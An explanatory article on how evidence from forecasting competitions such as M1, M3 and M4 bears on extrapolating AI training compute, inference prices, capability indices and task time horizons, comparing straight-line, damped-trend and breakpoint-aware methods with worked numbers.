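# What forecasting competitions imply for extrapolating AI compute, cost and capability trends

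## The AI trends being forecast and three ways to extend them

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a pattern to a quantity's past values and extends it into the future. Many expectations about artificial intelligence rest on this method. The computing power that developers use to train their largest models has grown by a roughly constant factor each year, the price of running a model of a given quality has dropped steeply, and AI systems have scored higher on standard tests and completed increasingly long tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that compute trends can guide near-term decisions because they follow from the economics of hardware.

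A forecaster can extend a series that has grown exponentially for years by continuing the growth unchanged, letting it fade, or fitting only the recent part and continuing that. Since 1982, statisticians have run competitions that score many forecasting methods on the same series, against data held back from fitting. Simple methods that let a trend fade have often beaten methods that continue it. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, an early paper on fading trends, observed that most methods at the time extended a trend indefinitely.

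Applying the competition result to AI would lower forecasts a lot. For a quantity now growing fivefold a year, assuming that growth slows moderately cuts the four-year forecast to a fourteenth of what a constant growth rate would give.

### What the four series measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers sometimes publish this figure. When they don't, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it, mainly by the two methods in its *Estimation*. The first counts the operations implied by the model's design and training data. The second multiplies chip time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed reached in real training runs, typically 30 to 50 percent. For example, OpenAI's ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on a processor with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second.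 At 30 percent of that speed, its training compute was roughly 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

These estimates can be far off. Epoch's 90 percent intervals range from a factor of 3 in either direction for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for cases like GPT-4, where the inputs to the estimate come from secondhand reporting. A factor of 31 is about two years of growth at fivefold a year.

Inference price is what a user pays to run a trained model, in US dollars per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers charge different rates for the text a user sends and the text a model returns, so Epoch AI averages the two, weighting input three to one. A model that costs $2 for input and $10 for output counts as $4. To hold quality fixed, the series records at each date the cheapest model so far that reaches a chosen score on a chosen test, so each combination of test and score has its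 own price series. Epoch left reasoning models out of this analysis. These models write out long working before they answer, and the price per token doesn't reflect the cost of that extra text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so a benchmark stops separating the best models once they all do well on it. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines at least four scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks, into one number. ECI points have no natural zero or outside unit, so Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

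*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation group METR, proposed measuring AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a job in many steps. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR estimates the horizon from a curve fitted to the agent's successes and failures.

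METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this number is not the time an agent can work unattended, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are those of skilled people new to the project. Since May 2026 METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is a problem for forecasting because the longest horizons tend to belong to the newest models, which are the starting point for extrapolation.

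### Growth on a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary chart, a series that grows fivefold a year looks nearly flat for most of its history and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale, constant percentage growth is a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM.

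Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models, those that use the most compute, at 5× a year since 2020. Two other ways of writing the same rate are common:

- In orders of magnitude, the yearly rate is the base-10 logarithm of 5, or about 0.7 OOM. Going back, 10 to the power 0.7 is 5.
- In doubling time, it is 12 months × log 2 ÷ log 5, or about 5.2 months. Going back, a year holds 12 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 2.3 doublings, and 2 to the power 2.3 is again about 5.

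Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the top models has grown about 10,000-fold, or four OOMs, since 2020. At this doubling time, that much growth takes a little under six years.

Small differences in the growth rate also compound. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6× a year for this trend, which corresponds to doubling times of 6 months and 4.6 months. Over four years, those rates produce 256-fold and 1,296-fold growth. So even a forecaster who assumes the growth rate won't change faces a fivefold range from uncertainty about the past rate alone.

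### The three rules from one starting point

Straight-line extrapolation continues the fitted growth rate unchanged. It suits a process whose causes are still at work and likely to stay so.

In a damped trend, each future step of growth is a fixed fraction of the one before. That fraction is the damping parameter, φ (phi). At φ = 1 there is no damping and the forecast is the straight line again, while at φ = 0 there is no further growth. One reason for damping is that growth tends to run into obstacles. Another is that a measured trend contains noise, and a forecast that continues the trend in full also continues the noise.

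Breakpoint-aware extrapolation starts by testing whether the level or growth rate of the series changed at some date, called a breakpoint. If so, the forecaster discards the earlier data and projects the trend since the latest breakpoint; otherwise, the result is the ordinary straight line. Sarma and colleagues make a similar recommendation, for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate. Discarding data makes the estimated slope more sensitive to chance, because a line through the last eighteen months is fitted to fewer points than a line through six years.

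All three rules apply here to the logarithm of training compute, price and time horizon. If a quantity rose from 0.2 to 1 over the past year, a straight line through the raw numbers adds 0.8 a year and reaches 4.2 after four years, while a straight line through the logarithms multiplies the quantity by 5 each year and reaches 625. For a falling price the slope is negative, and damping makes the price fall more slowly. The ECI needs no logarithm because its frontier, measured in points, already rises in a roughly straight line.

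Suppose a series has grown 5× a year on average over its whole record and stands at 1 at the forecast date. The table shows its extension under each rule, with a φ of 0.8 a year. Breakpoint-aware extrapolation has two columns because it depends on the test's result: one column assumes a recent slowdown to 3× a year, and the other a recent speed-up to 7×. All the numbers except the 5× are illustrative.

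| Years ahead | Straight line | Damped trend | Break, slowdown to 3× | Break, speed-up to 7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.6 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 9 | 49 |
| 3 | 125 | 23 | 27 | 343 |
| 4 | 625 | 45 | 81 | 2,401 |

Damping and a slowdown are hard to tell apart for the first two or three years. After that they diverge, because growth of 3× a year continues indefinitely while damped growth has a ceiling. With φ at 0.8, all the future steps add up to four of the original ones, so the damped forecast approaches 625 but never exceeds it. The straight line reaches 625 in year four. Damping can never produce a forecast above the straight line, whereas a breakpoint can move the forecast either way.

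A value of φ means little without its step length. A φ of 0.8 a year is the same as about 0.98 a month. Someone who took 0.8 from a study of monthly data and applied it to monthly steps of this series would forecast total future growth of only 1.7×, equal to four months of growth at the old pace.

Recent ECI scores show how much the choice can change a forecast. According to the November dashboard, the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting non-reasoning ones. The reasoning line reaches about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. The non-reasoning line, extended to the same day, reaches about 147. The 23-point gap is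 wider than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already exceeded the lower figure in June 2026, when it scored 162, and a damped version of the non-reasoning line would have been even further off.

This result doesn't clearly favor looking for breaks, because Epoch sorted the models by type knowing the outcome, and the two groups overlap in time. A forecaster in early 2025 who fitted one line through every record-setting model would already have included some reasoning models and gotten a steeper line than the 6-point one.

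### Forecast origins and forecast errors

Hindsight of this kind is the main hazard in comparing the rules. Forecasters normally guard against it by fixing a forecast origin, a date after which they may use no data, and comparing the forecast with what came later. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, this error is in orders of magnitude (OOMs), so a forecast ten times too high has an error of −1 and one ten times too low has an error of +1.

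A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI shows both how the method works and how easily hindsight enters it. The analysis starts from GPT-3, the largest model of May 2020 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and calculates the compute that steady growth would have predicted for GPT-4 in March 2023. Growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 5× gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the two predictions.

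But the 4× and 5× rates came largely from data through May 2024, including GPT-4. Epoch therefore also calculated the growth rates a forecaster could have measured by June 2020, which were 3.2× a year across all notable models and 6.9× a year for frontier models. From the same starting point, the slower rate gives about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-4 and the faster one about 7 × 10²⁵, errors of roughly +0.4 and −0.5 OOM. Epoch fairly calls this wider projection reasonably consistent with what happened, but it spans a ninefold range, compared with a threefold range for the later rates. And because the compute estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain by a factor of 31, errors of this size can't show which of the two 2020 rates was better.

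The result of a test with only one forecast origin depends on the date chosen. Damping will look better than it should if growth slows just after that date, and worse if growth speeds up. A rolling-origin test reduces this problem by using several dates. The forecaster hides everything after an early date, fits each rule to the remaining data, forecasts one, two and three years ahead and records the errors, then moves the origin forward and repeats the process. Averaging the errors separately for each lead time shows whether a rule that does well one year ahead still does well at three. The choices made in setting up the test also affect the result, and Tashman (2000) complained that researchers had never formally analysed them, which made studies of forecast accuracy hard to replicate and compare.

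Short records make forecasts of AI trends hard to test. Suppose a series begins in 2020 and runs for six years. If the first fit needs two years of data and the forecasts look three years ahead, the possible forecast origins all fall within a single year, and their forecasts cover largely the same events. Moving the origin every month would produce a dozen sets of errors but hardly more information than a single set.

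Revisions are another problem, because today's figures may differ from those a forecaster would have seen at the origin. Epoch computed the ECI growth rates above from scores it accessed on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a switch on 4 November to a Bayesian model for calculating the index. A strict test would use the scores as they stood on each past date, but Epoch introduced the index only in October 2025, so most of those dates have no such scores.

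## What forecasting competitions found about damping trends

Forecasting competitions score each method on hundreds or thousands of series, because you can rarely tell from one short series which method works better. The organisers withhold the end of each series, entrants forecast it from the rest, and the organisers compare the forecasts with the real values. Entrants usually forecast each series from only one date, but the dates and fields vary across series, so a single recession or boom has less influence on the average score. The best-known are the M competitions, named after Spyros Makridakis, the forecasting researcher who organised them.

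### How the competitions measure error

In the first competition the main measure was the mean absolute percentage error, as Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, point out. It expresses each miss as a percentage of the actual value and averages the results. The later rounds mostly use two other measures:

- The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides the size of the miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value, multiplies by 100, and averages over the forecast periods. A forecast of 120 for an actual value of 100 scores 18.
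- The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average miss by the average change from one period to the next in the data used for fitting. In seasonal data, the comparison is with the same season a year earlier. If a series rises by the same amount every year, a flat forecast over six years misses by one step, then two, and so on up to six, which gives a MASE of 3.5.

sMAPE has a bias that Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, work through: it is kinder to forecasts that are too high. A forecast of 80 for an actual value of 100 scores 22, although it misses by as much as the forecast of 120. For positive quantities sMAPE also cannot exceed 200. A forecast ten times too high scores 164 and one a hundred times too high scores 196, so the measure barely separates errors that differ by an order of magnitude. This hardly matters for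 sales figures that grow a few percent a year. For training compute, errors in OOMs are more informative.

### M1 and the trends that overshot

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the competition now known as M1. It used 1,001 series from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. Experts used 24 methods to forecast six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead. Three of the methods, including the Box-Jenkins procedure, covered only a sample of 111 series. Box-Jenkins took an analyst more than an hour per series.

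Statistically sophisticated methods did no better than simple ones when the data were noisy. Averaging the forecasts of a few methods improved accuracy.

Whether extrapolating a trend improved forecasts depended on how often the data were recorded. Exponential smoothing is a running average that gives recent observations more weight. Its simplest version, single smoothing, forecasts a flat line. Holt's method adds a running estimate of the trend and continues it unchanged. Among 21 methods, Holt's method ranked on average about one place higher than single smoothing on yearly series and slightly lower on monthly series. Both differences were statistically significant, but the two methods' average ranks were almost equal over the full collection. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that randomness matters more in monthly data and in data from individual firms.

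Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie noticed that methods with a linear trend typically overshot at long lead times. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985), they added a damping parameter to Holt's method and ran the modified method on the same 1,001 series.

### The damped-trend equations

The method keeps two running estimates, a level and a trend, and updates both whenever a new value arrives:

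- level now = α × new value + (1 − α) × (previous level + φ × previous trend)
- trend now = γ × (level now − previous level) + (1 − γ) × φ × previous trend

The weights α and γ lie between 0 and 1. A high α moves the level quickly toward the newest value, and a high γ lets the latest change in level dominate the trend. The forecast for h periods ahead is then:

- forecast = level now + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend now

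When φ is 1, the sum in brackets equals h and the method is Holt's. A φ above 1 would make the trend accelerate, which Gardner and McKenzie thought was probably dangerous in an automatic system.

Without damping, the series that grows fivefold a year reaches 125 times its starting value after three years. When the formula is applied to the series' logarithm with φ at 0.9, the yearly steps shrink to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 of their undamped size. They add up to about 2.44, so the series reaches about 5^2.44, or 51, times its starting value. Yearly growth slows to 4.3×, 3.7× and 3.2×. With φ at 0.8, the steps add up to 1.95, which gives the 23× in the earlier table.

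Moving φ from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore cuts the three-year forecast by more than half, almost as much as introducing damping did. The difference grows at longer horizons. At a φ of 0.9, all future steps add up to nine, which limits total growth to about two million times, compared with 625 times at 0.8. For a fast-growing series, the decision to damp therefore settles very little without a choice of φ.

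### The 1985 test

For each series, Gardner and McKenzie chose the values of α, γ and φ that gave the smallest squared errors when forecasting one period ahead, using only the data before the held-out ending. The table gives the resulting mean absolute percentage errors on the M1 series.

| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
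| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 |
| Overall | 16.2 | 18.1 |

Damping reduced the average error by about an eighth at 18 periods ahead and did not increase it at short lead times. The median error fell much less, from 8.8 to 8.4 overall, and the linear trend had a slightly lower median at four and six periods ahead. Damping helped mainly by preventing some very large misses, and it made little difference for a typical series until the later horizons.

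The best-known evidence that damping helps at long range is about forecasts only 12 to 18 months ahead. Forecasts for yearly series stopped at six periods and those for quarterly series at eight, so the results at 12 and 18 periods come entirely from monthly data.

Most of the 20 yearly series in the sample of 111 had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and accuracy was about the same as with a linear trend. Quarterly and monthly trends were far more erratic, and the procedure damped more than 70 percent of those series.

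M1 also included FORSYS, a commercial system by Rudolf Lewandowski that damped the trend in every series, and damped it faster when the data were noisier. It generally had the lowest median error of any method, but its mean error was poor because it missed very badly on some series. Gardner and McKenzie found that its long-range forecasts fell well below the data whenever a series had a strong trend. Of the M1 results, this is the strongest reason for caution about damping AI trends by default.

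Part of the error in the linear trend forecasts came from poor starting values, which weakens the case against linear trends. In the original 1982 results, Holt's method had an overall error of 22.9 percent, and 48.3 percent at 18 periods. Gardner and McKenzie reduced the overall error to 18.1 percent just by choosing better starting values for the level and trend. Damping then reduced it to 16.2 percent, so the better starting values accounted for more than two thirds of the total improvement.

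Their test was also not quite blind. They fitted the method without using the held-out end of each series, but they designed it after seeing that linear trends had overshot on those same series. Later competitions provided new data.

### M3 and M4

Makridakis and Hibon (2000) reported the results of M3, which followed a small second round, in *The M3-Competition*. M3 tested 24 entries, including research methods and commercial software, on 3,003 series. The International Institute of Forecasters lists 645 yearly, 756 quarterly and 1,428 monthly series, and 174 at other intervals. Population statistics made up 245 of the yearly series, more than any other field. M3 used the same forecast horizons as M1 for yearly, quarterly and monthly data.

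M4 ran from January to May 2018 and was far larger, with 100,000 series. Of these, 95 percent were yearly, quarterly or monthly, again with horizons of six, eight and 18 periods respectively. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*, 50 of the 248 participants submitted forecasts for every series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods, including benchmarks.

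The simple method that did best in M3 is called Theta. *The Optimised Theta Method* (Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2015) explains how it works. After removing any seasonal pattern, the forecaster fits a straight line through the whole series. The forecaster then makes a second version of the series, doubling every deviation from that line, and forecasts it with single smoothing, which gives a flat line. The final forecast is the average of the flat line and the extended straight line, so it has half the original slope. Theta therefore discounts the trend heavily, but the discount doesn't grow with the horizon, and the forecast stays a straight line.

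M4's organisers also set a benchmark called Comb, which averages the forecasts from single smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend. The table compares these methods. Fioruci and colleagues recalculated the M3 figures, and Sbrana and Silvestrini (2024) recalculated those for M4's 23,000 yearly series in *The R codes*. Lower figures are better throughout.

| Method | M3 yearly, sMAPE | M3 monthly, sMAPE | M4 yearly, sMAPE | M4 yearly, MASE |
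|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single smoothing (flat) | 17.8 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 3.98 |
| Holt (linear trend) | 19.6 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 3.58 |
| Damped trend | 17.2 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 3.37 |
| Theta (half the slope) | 16.7 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 3.38 |
| Comb (average of the top three rows) | – | – | 14.9 | 3.28 |

The damped trend beat Holt's method in every column, with an sMAPE 12 percent lower on yearly M3 series and 8 percent lower on yearly M4 series. These results contradict the M1 result for yearly data, but that result came from 20 series, so the later ones deserve much more weight. On yearly M3 data, Holt's method was also less accurate than a forecast of no change, which had an sMAPE of 17.9.

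Whether a linear trend is better than no trend depends on the error measure. On the yearly M4 series, Holt's method, which extrapolates a linear trend, was slightly worse than single smoothing, which forecasts a flat line, by sMAPE and clearly better by MASE. MASE divides each error by the usual yearly change, so it penalises a flat forecast heavily when a series climbs steadily. sMAPE measures errors in percentage terms, so it penalises the same forecast only lightly if the series climbs just a few percent a year.

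Small differences between M4 scores call for some caution because they can depend on the software used. When *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) reproduced M4's simple methods in new software, the no-change forecasts matched the published scores exactly, but the sMAPE of Holt's method on yearly data came out 4 percent higher. That discrepancy is about as large as the gap between the damped trend and Theta. The gap between Holt's method and the damped trend is larger, so it is more reliable.

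Rankings can also change with the forecast origin. Castle and colleagues tested two variants of Theta on yearly M3 data, then removed the last observation from every series and tested them again. The variant that had been slightly behind moved ahead.

In M4, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. The winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, joined exponential smoothing to a neural network and was close to 10 percent more accurate than Comb by sMAPE. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) ran 1,000 of the monthly M4 series through foundation models for forecasting, which are large networks trained beforehand on many other series. On the competition's overall score, which averages sMAPE and MASE relative to a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, Theta and Comb improved on that forecast by 7 to 9 percent. Four of the original M4 entries, including Smyl's, beat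 every foundation model.

### A trend that never fades can also win

In the same recalculation of the yearly M4 series, an undamped model beat the damped trend, Theta and Comb, a result that damping alone can't explain. The model, which is Sbrana and Silvestrini's own, lets the level move up and down with the data but keeps growth at one constant amount per year, estimated from the whole series, so its forecast is a straight line. Its sMAPE was 13.5 and its MASE 3.05. The program does not allow the growth amount to be negative, which probably helps in a collection where most series rise.

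Castle and colleagues got almost exactly the same accuracy on these 23,000 yearly series with a different model. It works with logarithms and projects growth at half the series' average rate, and it scored 13.55 and 3.05. Projecting full growth in constant amounts therefore did about as well as projecting half the growth in percentages. Both models came after the competition, when the held-out endings were public.

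Both estimate growth from the whole record. Holt's method instead revises its trend with every observation, so one unusual year can tilt the entire forecast. Much of the benefit of damping in these competitions probably comes from limiting this effect. A straight line fitted to six years of AI training compute is less sensitive to a single unusual year, so the poor results of Holt's method are only partial evidence against it.

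The competitions' simple benchmark methods, including Holt's and the damped trend, also fit AI forecasting poorly because they worked with the raw numbers. Their linear trends added a constant amount each period instead of multiplying by a constant factor. At growth of 3 percent a year, the two approaches give similar total growth over six years (18 percent and 19 percent), but at fivefold annual growth they give very different forecasts. The competitions found that damping usually improves on adding a constant amount, but they provide very little evidence about whether to damp rapid exponential growth.

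### Most fitted series were special cases

In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2011) found that when the method is fitted to a series, one or more of α, γ and φ often comes out at exactly 0 or 1, which reduces it to a simpler method. With φ at 1, it becomes Holt's method. With γ at 0, the trend stops responding to new data, leaving a fixed drift that may or may not fade. With α at 1 and no trend, it becomes a random walk, whose forecast repeats the last value. It can also become a deterministic trend, a fixed straight line that new data never move.

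When Gardner and McKenzie fitted the damped trend method to all 3,003 M3 series, only 43 percent ended up with the full damped trend. The most common alternative, at 25 percent, was single smoothing with a drift that is set at the start and gradually dies out. Holt's undamped method accounted for 10 percent, and the plain random walk for none.

Damping was still the usual outcome, with φ strictly between 0 and 1 in 84 percent of the series, counting the special cases that include damping. This share depends on how often the data were recorded and on the starting values used in the fitting. Gardner and McKenzie set the initial level and trend in two ways, by fitting a line to the first five observations and by fitting one to all of them. The shares below are sums of their categories for yearly series and for the whole collection.

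| Trend or drift in the fitted method | Yearly, five-observation start | Yearly, full-series start | All series, five-observation start | All series, full-series start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | 71% | 57% | 84% | 70% |
| Continues undamped | 29% | 43% | 15% | 30% |

Between 30% and 40% of yearly series therefore needed no damping. Of all the competition series, the yearly ones are most like a yearly record of AI progress.

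The table also shows that the data determined φ only weakly. Changing the starting values moved a seventh of all the series from one row to the other, but the average sMAPE was 13.5 with one start and 13.8 with the other. For many series, a fading trend and a continuing one must have fitted the past about equally well. Mistakes in choosing between them partly cancel across the thousands of series in a competition. They can't cancel for a forecaster with only one series, and at fivefold growth the two fits lead to very different forecasts.

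Gardner and McKenzie also interpret φ as the probability that the current trend survives each period. If it doesn't survive, it either stops or gives way to a new trend. The damped forecast is the average over these possible futures. A φ of 0.9 a year means the current trend has a one-in-ten chance of ending each year.

On this view, φ measures how persistent a trend is, and the competitions support estimating it separately for each series rather than applying one value, such as 0.8, to all of them. FORSYS damped every series and failed where trends were strong. The damped-trend method did well partly because it could leave strong trends undamped.

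However, the fitting procedure selects φ by how accurately it forecasts past data one period ahead. If a trend has held steady for the whole record, the procedure will set φ close to 1, even if there is an obstacle two years ahead that hasn't yet affected the data. Fitting for longer lead times may not help much. When Makridakis and colleagues tuned Holt's method separately for each horizon in M1, they found no significant gain in accuracy.

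### M5, M6 and overconfidence

The next two competitions, M5 and M6, provide little evidence about damping. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2021) describes a contest in which entrants forecast daily retail sales 28 days ahead, a span in which long-run growth hardly matters. In M6, held in 2022 and 2023, entrants gave the probability that each of 100 shares and funds would land in each fifth of a ranking by return. Most of them scored worse than a forecast that gave every fifth a 20 percent chance, which is usually a sign of overconfidence.

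M4 had already exposed a similar problem in the forecast ranges its organisers invited entrants to submit. Castle and colleagues had to widen the ranges they got from the standard formula, because the yearly and quarterly series took large jumps more often than the usual bell curve allows. They could imitate the yearly data well only by adding a big shock in about 1 percent of periods. Damping the trend lowers the central forecast of a growing series, but a forecaster who puts a narrow range around that lower forecast can be just as overconfident as before.

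### How far the results carry over to AI

The competitions measured average accuracy over large collections of mostly business, economic and population series. If we know nothing else about a new series of that kind, we can reasonably expect a method that can damp the trend to beat Holt's method. But the competitions' results don't determine the right damping parameter φ for a single fast-growing technology.

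Castle and colleagues found that simulated series with average growth of about 3 percent a year and typical yearly shocks of about 6 percent closely resemble the yearly M4 data. With noise twice as large as growth, much of any recent trend is chance, so discounting it makes sense. In their simulations, discounting hurt accuracy more as growth increased. When they raised average growth from 1 to 5 percent a year, which is still far below fivefold, Theta's sMAPE rose from 13.6 to 22.4. The sMAPE of the version that halves growth on a logarithmic scale rose only from 13.0 to 16.6, so a good part of the increase in Theta's error came from ignoring compounding.

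A different method can look best on a narrower group of series. A method called Robust Trend had done well on a set of telecommunications series. Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998) compared it with the leading M1 methods on both the telecommunications and M1 series in *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*. They found that the telecommunications series were more alike than the M1 series, but M1's main conclusions still held. AI series could be another such group, but no competition has included enough of them to test this.

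Entrants also had to forecast without knowing what drove their series. Armstrong and Lusk note in *The Accuracy of Alternative Extrapolation Models* that M1 supplied no data on causes. M4 removed the names and dates. Someone forecasting training compute, by contrast, knows about chip orders and construction plans. Rule-based forecasting is meant to use this kind of knowledge when deciding whether to damp a trend.

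The six-year horizon for yearly data covers little growth by AI standards, though it seems long enough in years for most AI forecasts. A series growing 3 percent a year takes six years to grow by 19 percent, while training compute growing fivefold a year increases by that much in about six weeks.

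## When damping helps: causal forces and technology series

A forecaster who knows why a series is growing has information that most competition entrants lacked. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, spent decades developing rules for using it. In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) reduced them to one instruction, "be conservative," meaning that a forecast should be consistent with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They had started from the narrower idea of predicting less change when uncertain, but dropped it because the evidence sometimes supports a large change. For example, if a poor country has just cut its trade barriers, trimming its growth forecast would ignore relevant knowledge.

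### The damping guidelines and their evidence

The Golden Rule has 28 guidelines. Armstrong and colleagues found 105 papers with relevant comparisons and counted 102 of them as support. Following a guideline reduced error by 31 percent on average. *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), a reply to critics, reports that violating one guideline raises error by 44 percent, which is nearly the same result stated in reverse.

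Four of the guidelines tell forecasters when to modify a trend, usually by damping it.

| Modify the trend if | Papers measuring the effect | Average error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| the series is variable or unstable | 8 | 12% |
| the past trend conflicts with its known causes | 1 | 31% |
| the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back | 1 | 43% |
| the short- and long-term trends have opposite directions | 0 | – |

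There is less evidence than the overall count suggests. The eight papers on unstable series include the reports on M1 and M3 and Gardner and McKenzie's 1985 test, so they mostly repeat the competition evidence. Armstrong had earlier estimated the gain from this kind of damping at about 4.6 percent, and the 12 percent figure comes from re-analysing the same literature. The 43 percent figure comes from a study of first-year sales of new medicines that did not involve damping. It found that averaging the growth of similar products beat a standard marketing model fitted to 13 weeks of data.

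Armstrong and colleagues also warn against damping a steady trend with persistent causes. Their example is Moore's law, which they describe as a doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. The trend had held for half a century, and they saw reason to expect its causes to persist. Forecasting a slowdown without strong evidence that those causes had changed would therefore not be conservative.

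Another guideline is to use the longest relevant series, because a forecaster can strongly influence the result by choosing the starting point. One fertility model predicted a rise when its developers fitted it to 5 years of data and a fall when they used 30. This is a reason to be careful with breakpoint-aware extrapolation, which discards old data whenever a test finds a break.

### Gardner's case for estimating φ

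Everette Gardner, who helped to invent the damped trend, supports conservative forecasting but not the reliance on judgment. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015), he recommends estimating φ by fitting the method to the data.

Gardner agrees with damping unstable series, but thinks people are bad at judging how unstable a series must be before they should damp it. He has doubts about the other three guidelines:

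- Damping a trend that conflicts with its causes requires the forecaster to notice in real time that the causes have changed, or to predict that they will.
- Damping whenever the forecast is longer than the record is too cautious. Gardner regularly forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem. Mergers and policy changes often leave him with little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth.
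- Pulling a short-term trend back toward the long-term one can fail at a turning point. When a product's growth phase ends, the slowdown first looks like a short-term departure, and the adjusted forecast comes out too high.

He also converts φ into the average time a trend lasts before it changes, which is φ ÷ (1 − φ) periods. A trend lasts nine periods on average at a φ of 0.9, four at 0.8 and one at 0.5. Someone who damps the trend in AI compute with an annual φ of 0.8 implicitly assumes that its growth rates last about four years on average.

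Gardner concedes that the damped trend may forecast too low when a series trends strongly. Forecasters who use his approach also need to judge causes, since the damping parameter φ is fitted to past data and can't account for new obstacles.

### How rule-based forecasting uses causes

Rule-based forecasting is the most developed attempt to put such judgments into an extrapolation. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1992) sets out 99 rules, drawn largely from recordings of five experts talking through forecasts of six series. The forecaster first classifies the causal force, the net direction in which known causes push the series.

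| Causal force | Direction of the push | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up, whatever the past trend | Unit sales of computers |
| Decay | Down, whatever the past trend | Cost of producing computers |
| Supporting | The same way as the past trend | Property prices, possibly |
| Opposing | Against the past trend | Inventories relative to sales |
| Regressing | Toward an average | An athlete's batting average |
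| Unknown | Unclear | Exchange rates |

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. The forecaster corrects odd observations and records other features of the series, such as whether its recent trend is unstable. If the series grows by percentages, the remaining steps use logarithms.
2. Four methods each supply a trend. One is a random walk, which has no trend, another is a straight line through the whole record, and two are forms of exponential smoothing that follow recent movements. The rules average the four trends, and they give the random walk more weight if the causal force is unknown or conflicts with the trend.
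3. The rules set a damping percentage for the long-range forecast. They add 5 points if the force is unknown, 5 for each trend (long-term or recent) that runs against the force, and 10 if the recent trend is unstable. They also add an amount for scatter around the fitted line, and double it unless the force agrees with the trend.
4. An undamped short-range forecast gradually gives way to the damped long-range one over about six years.

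A damping percentage of 5 is roughly a φ of 0.95 a year, except that the first year's step keeps its full size.

### Results on the M1 yearly series

Collopy and Armstrong tested the rules on 90 yearly M1 series and compared them with an equally weighted average of smoothing methods. The rules' median error was 13 percent lower one year ahead and 42 percent lower six years ahead.

However, the equally weighted average was a weak benchmark for six-year-ahead forecasts. In *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, Gardner (1999) ran the damped trend alone on the same series.

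| Median percentage error, 90 series | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.8 | 26.0 |
| Equally weighted average | 3.5 | 20.7 |
| Damped trend | 2.8 | 14.8 |
| Rule-based forecasting | 3.0 | 11.9 |

The damped trend, a single fitted method, therefore achieved most of the improvement. The rules kept an advantage of about a fifth at six years, but the damped trend was more accurate in the last batch of 36 series.

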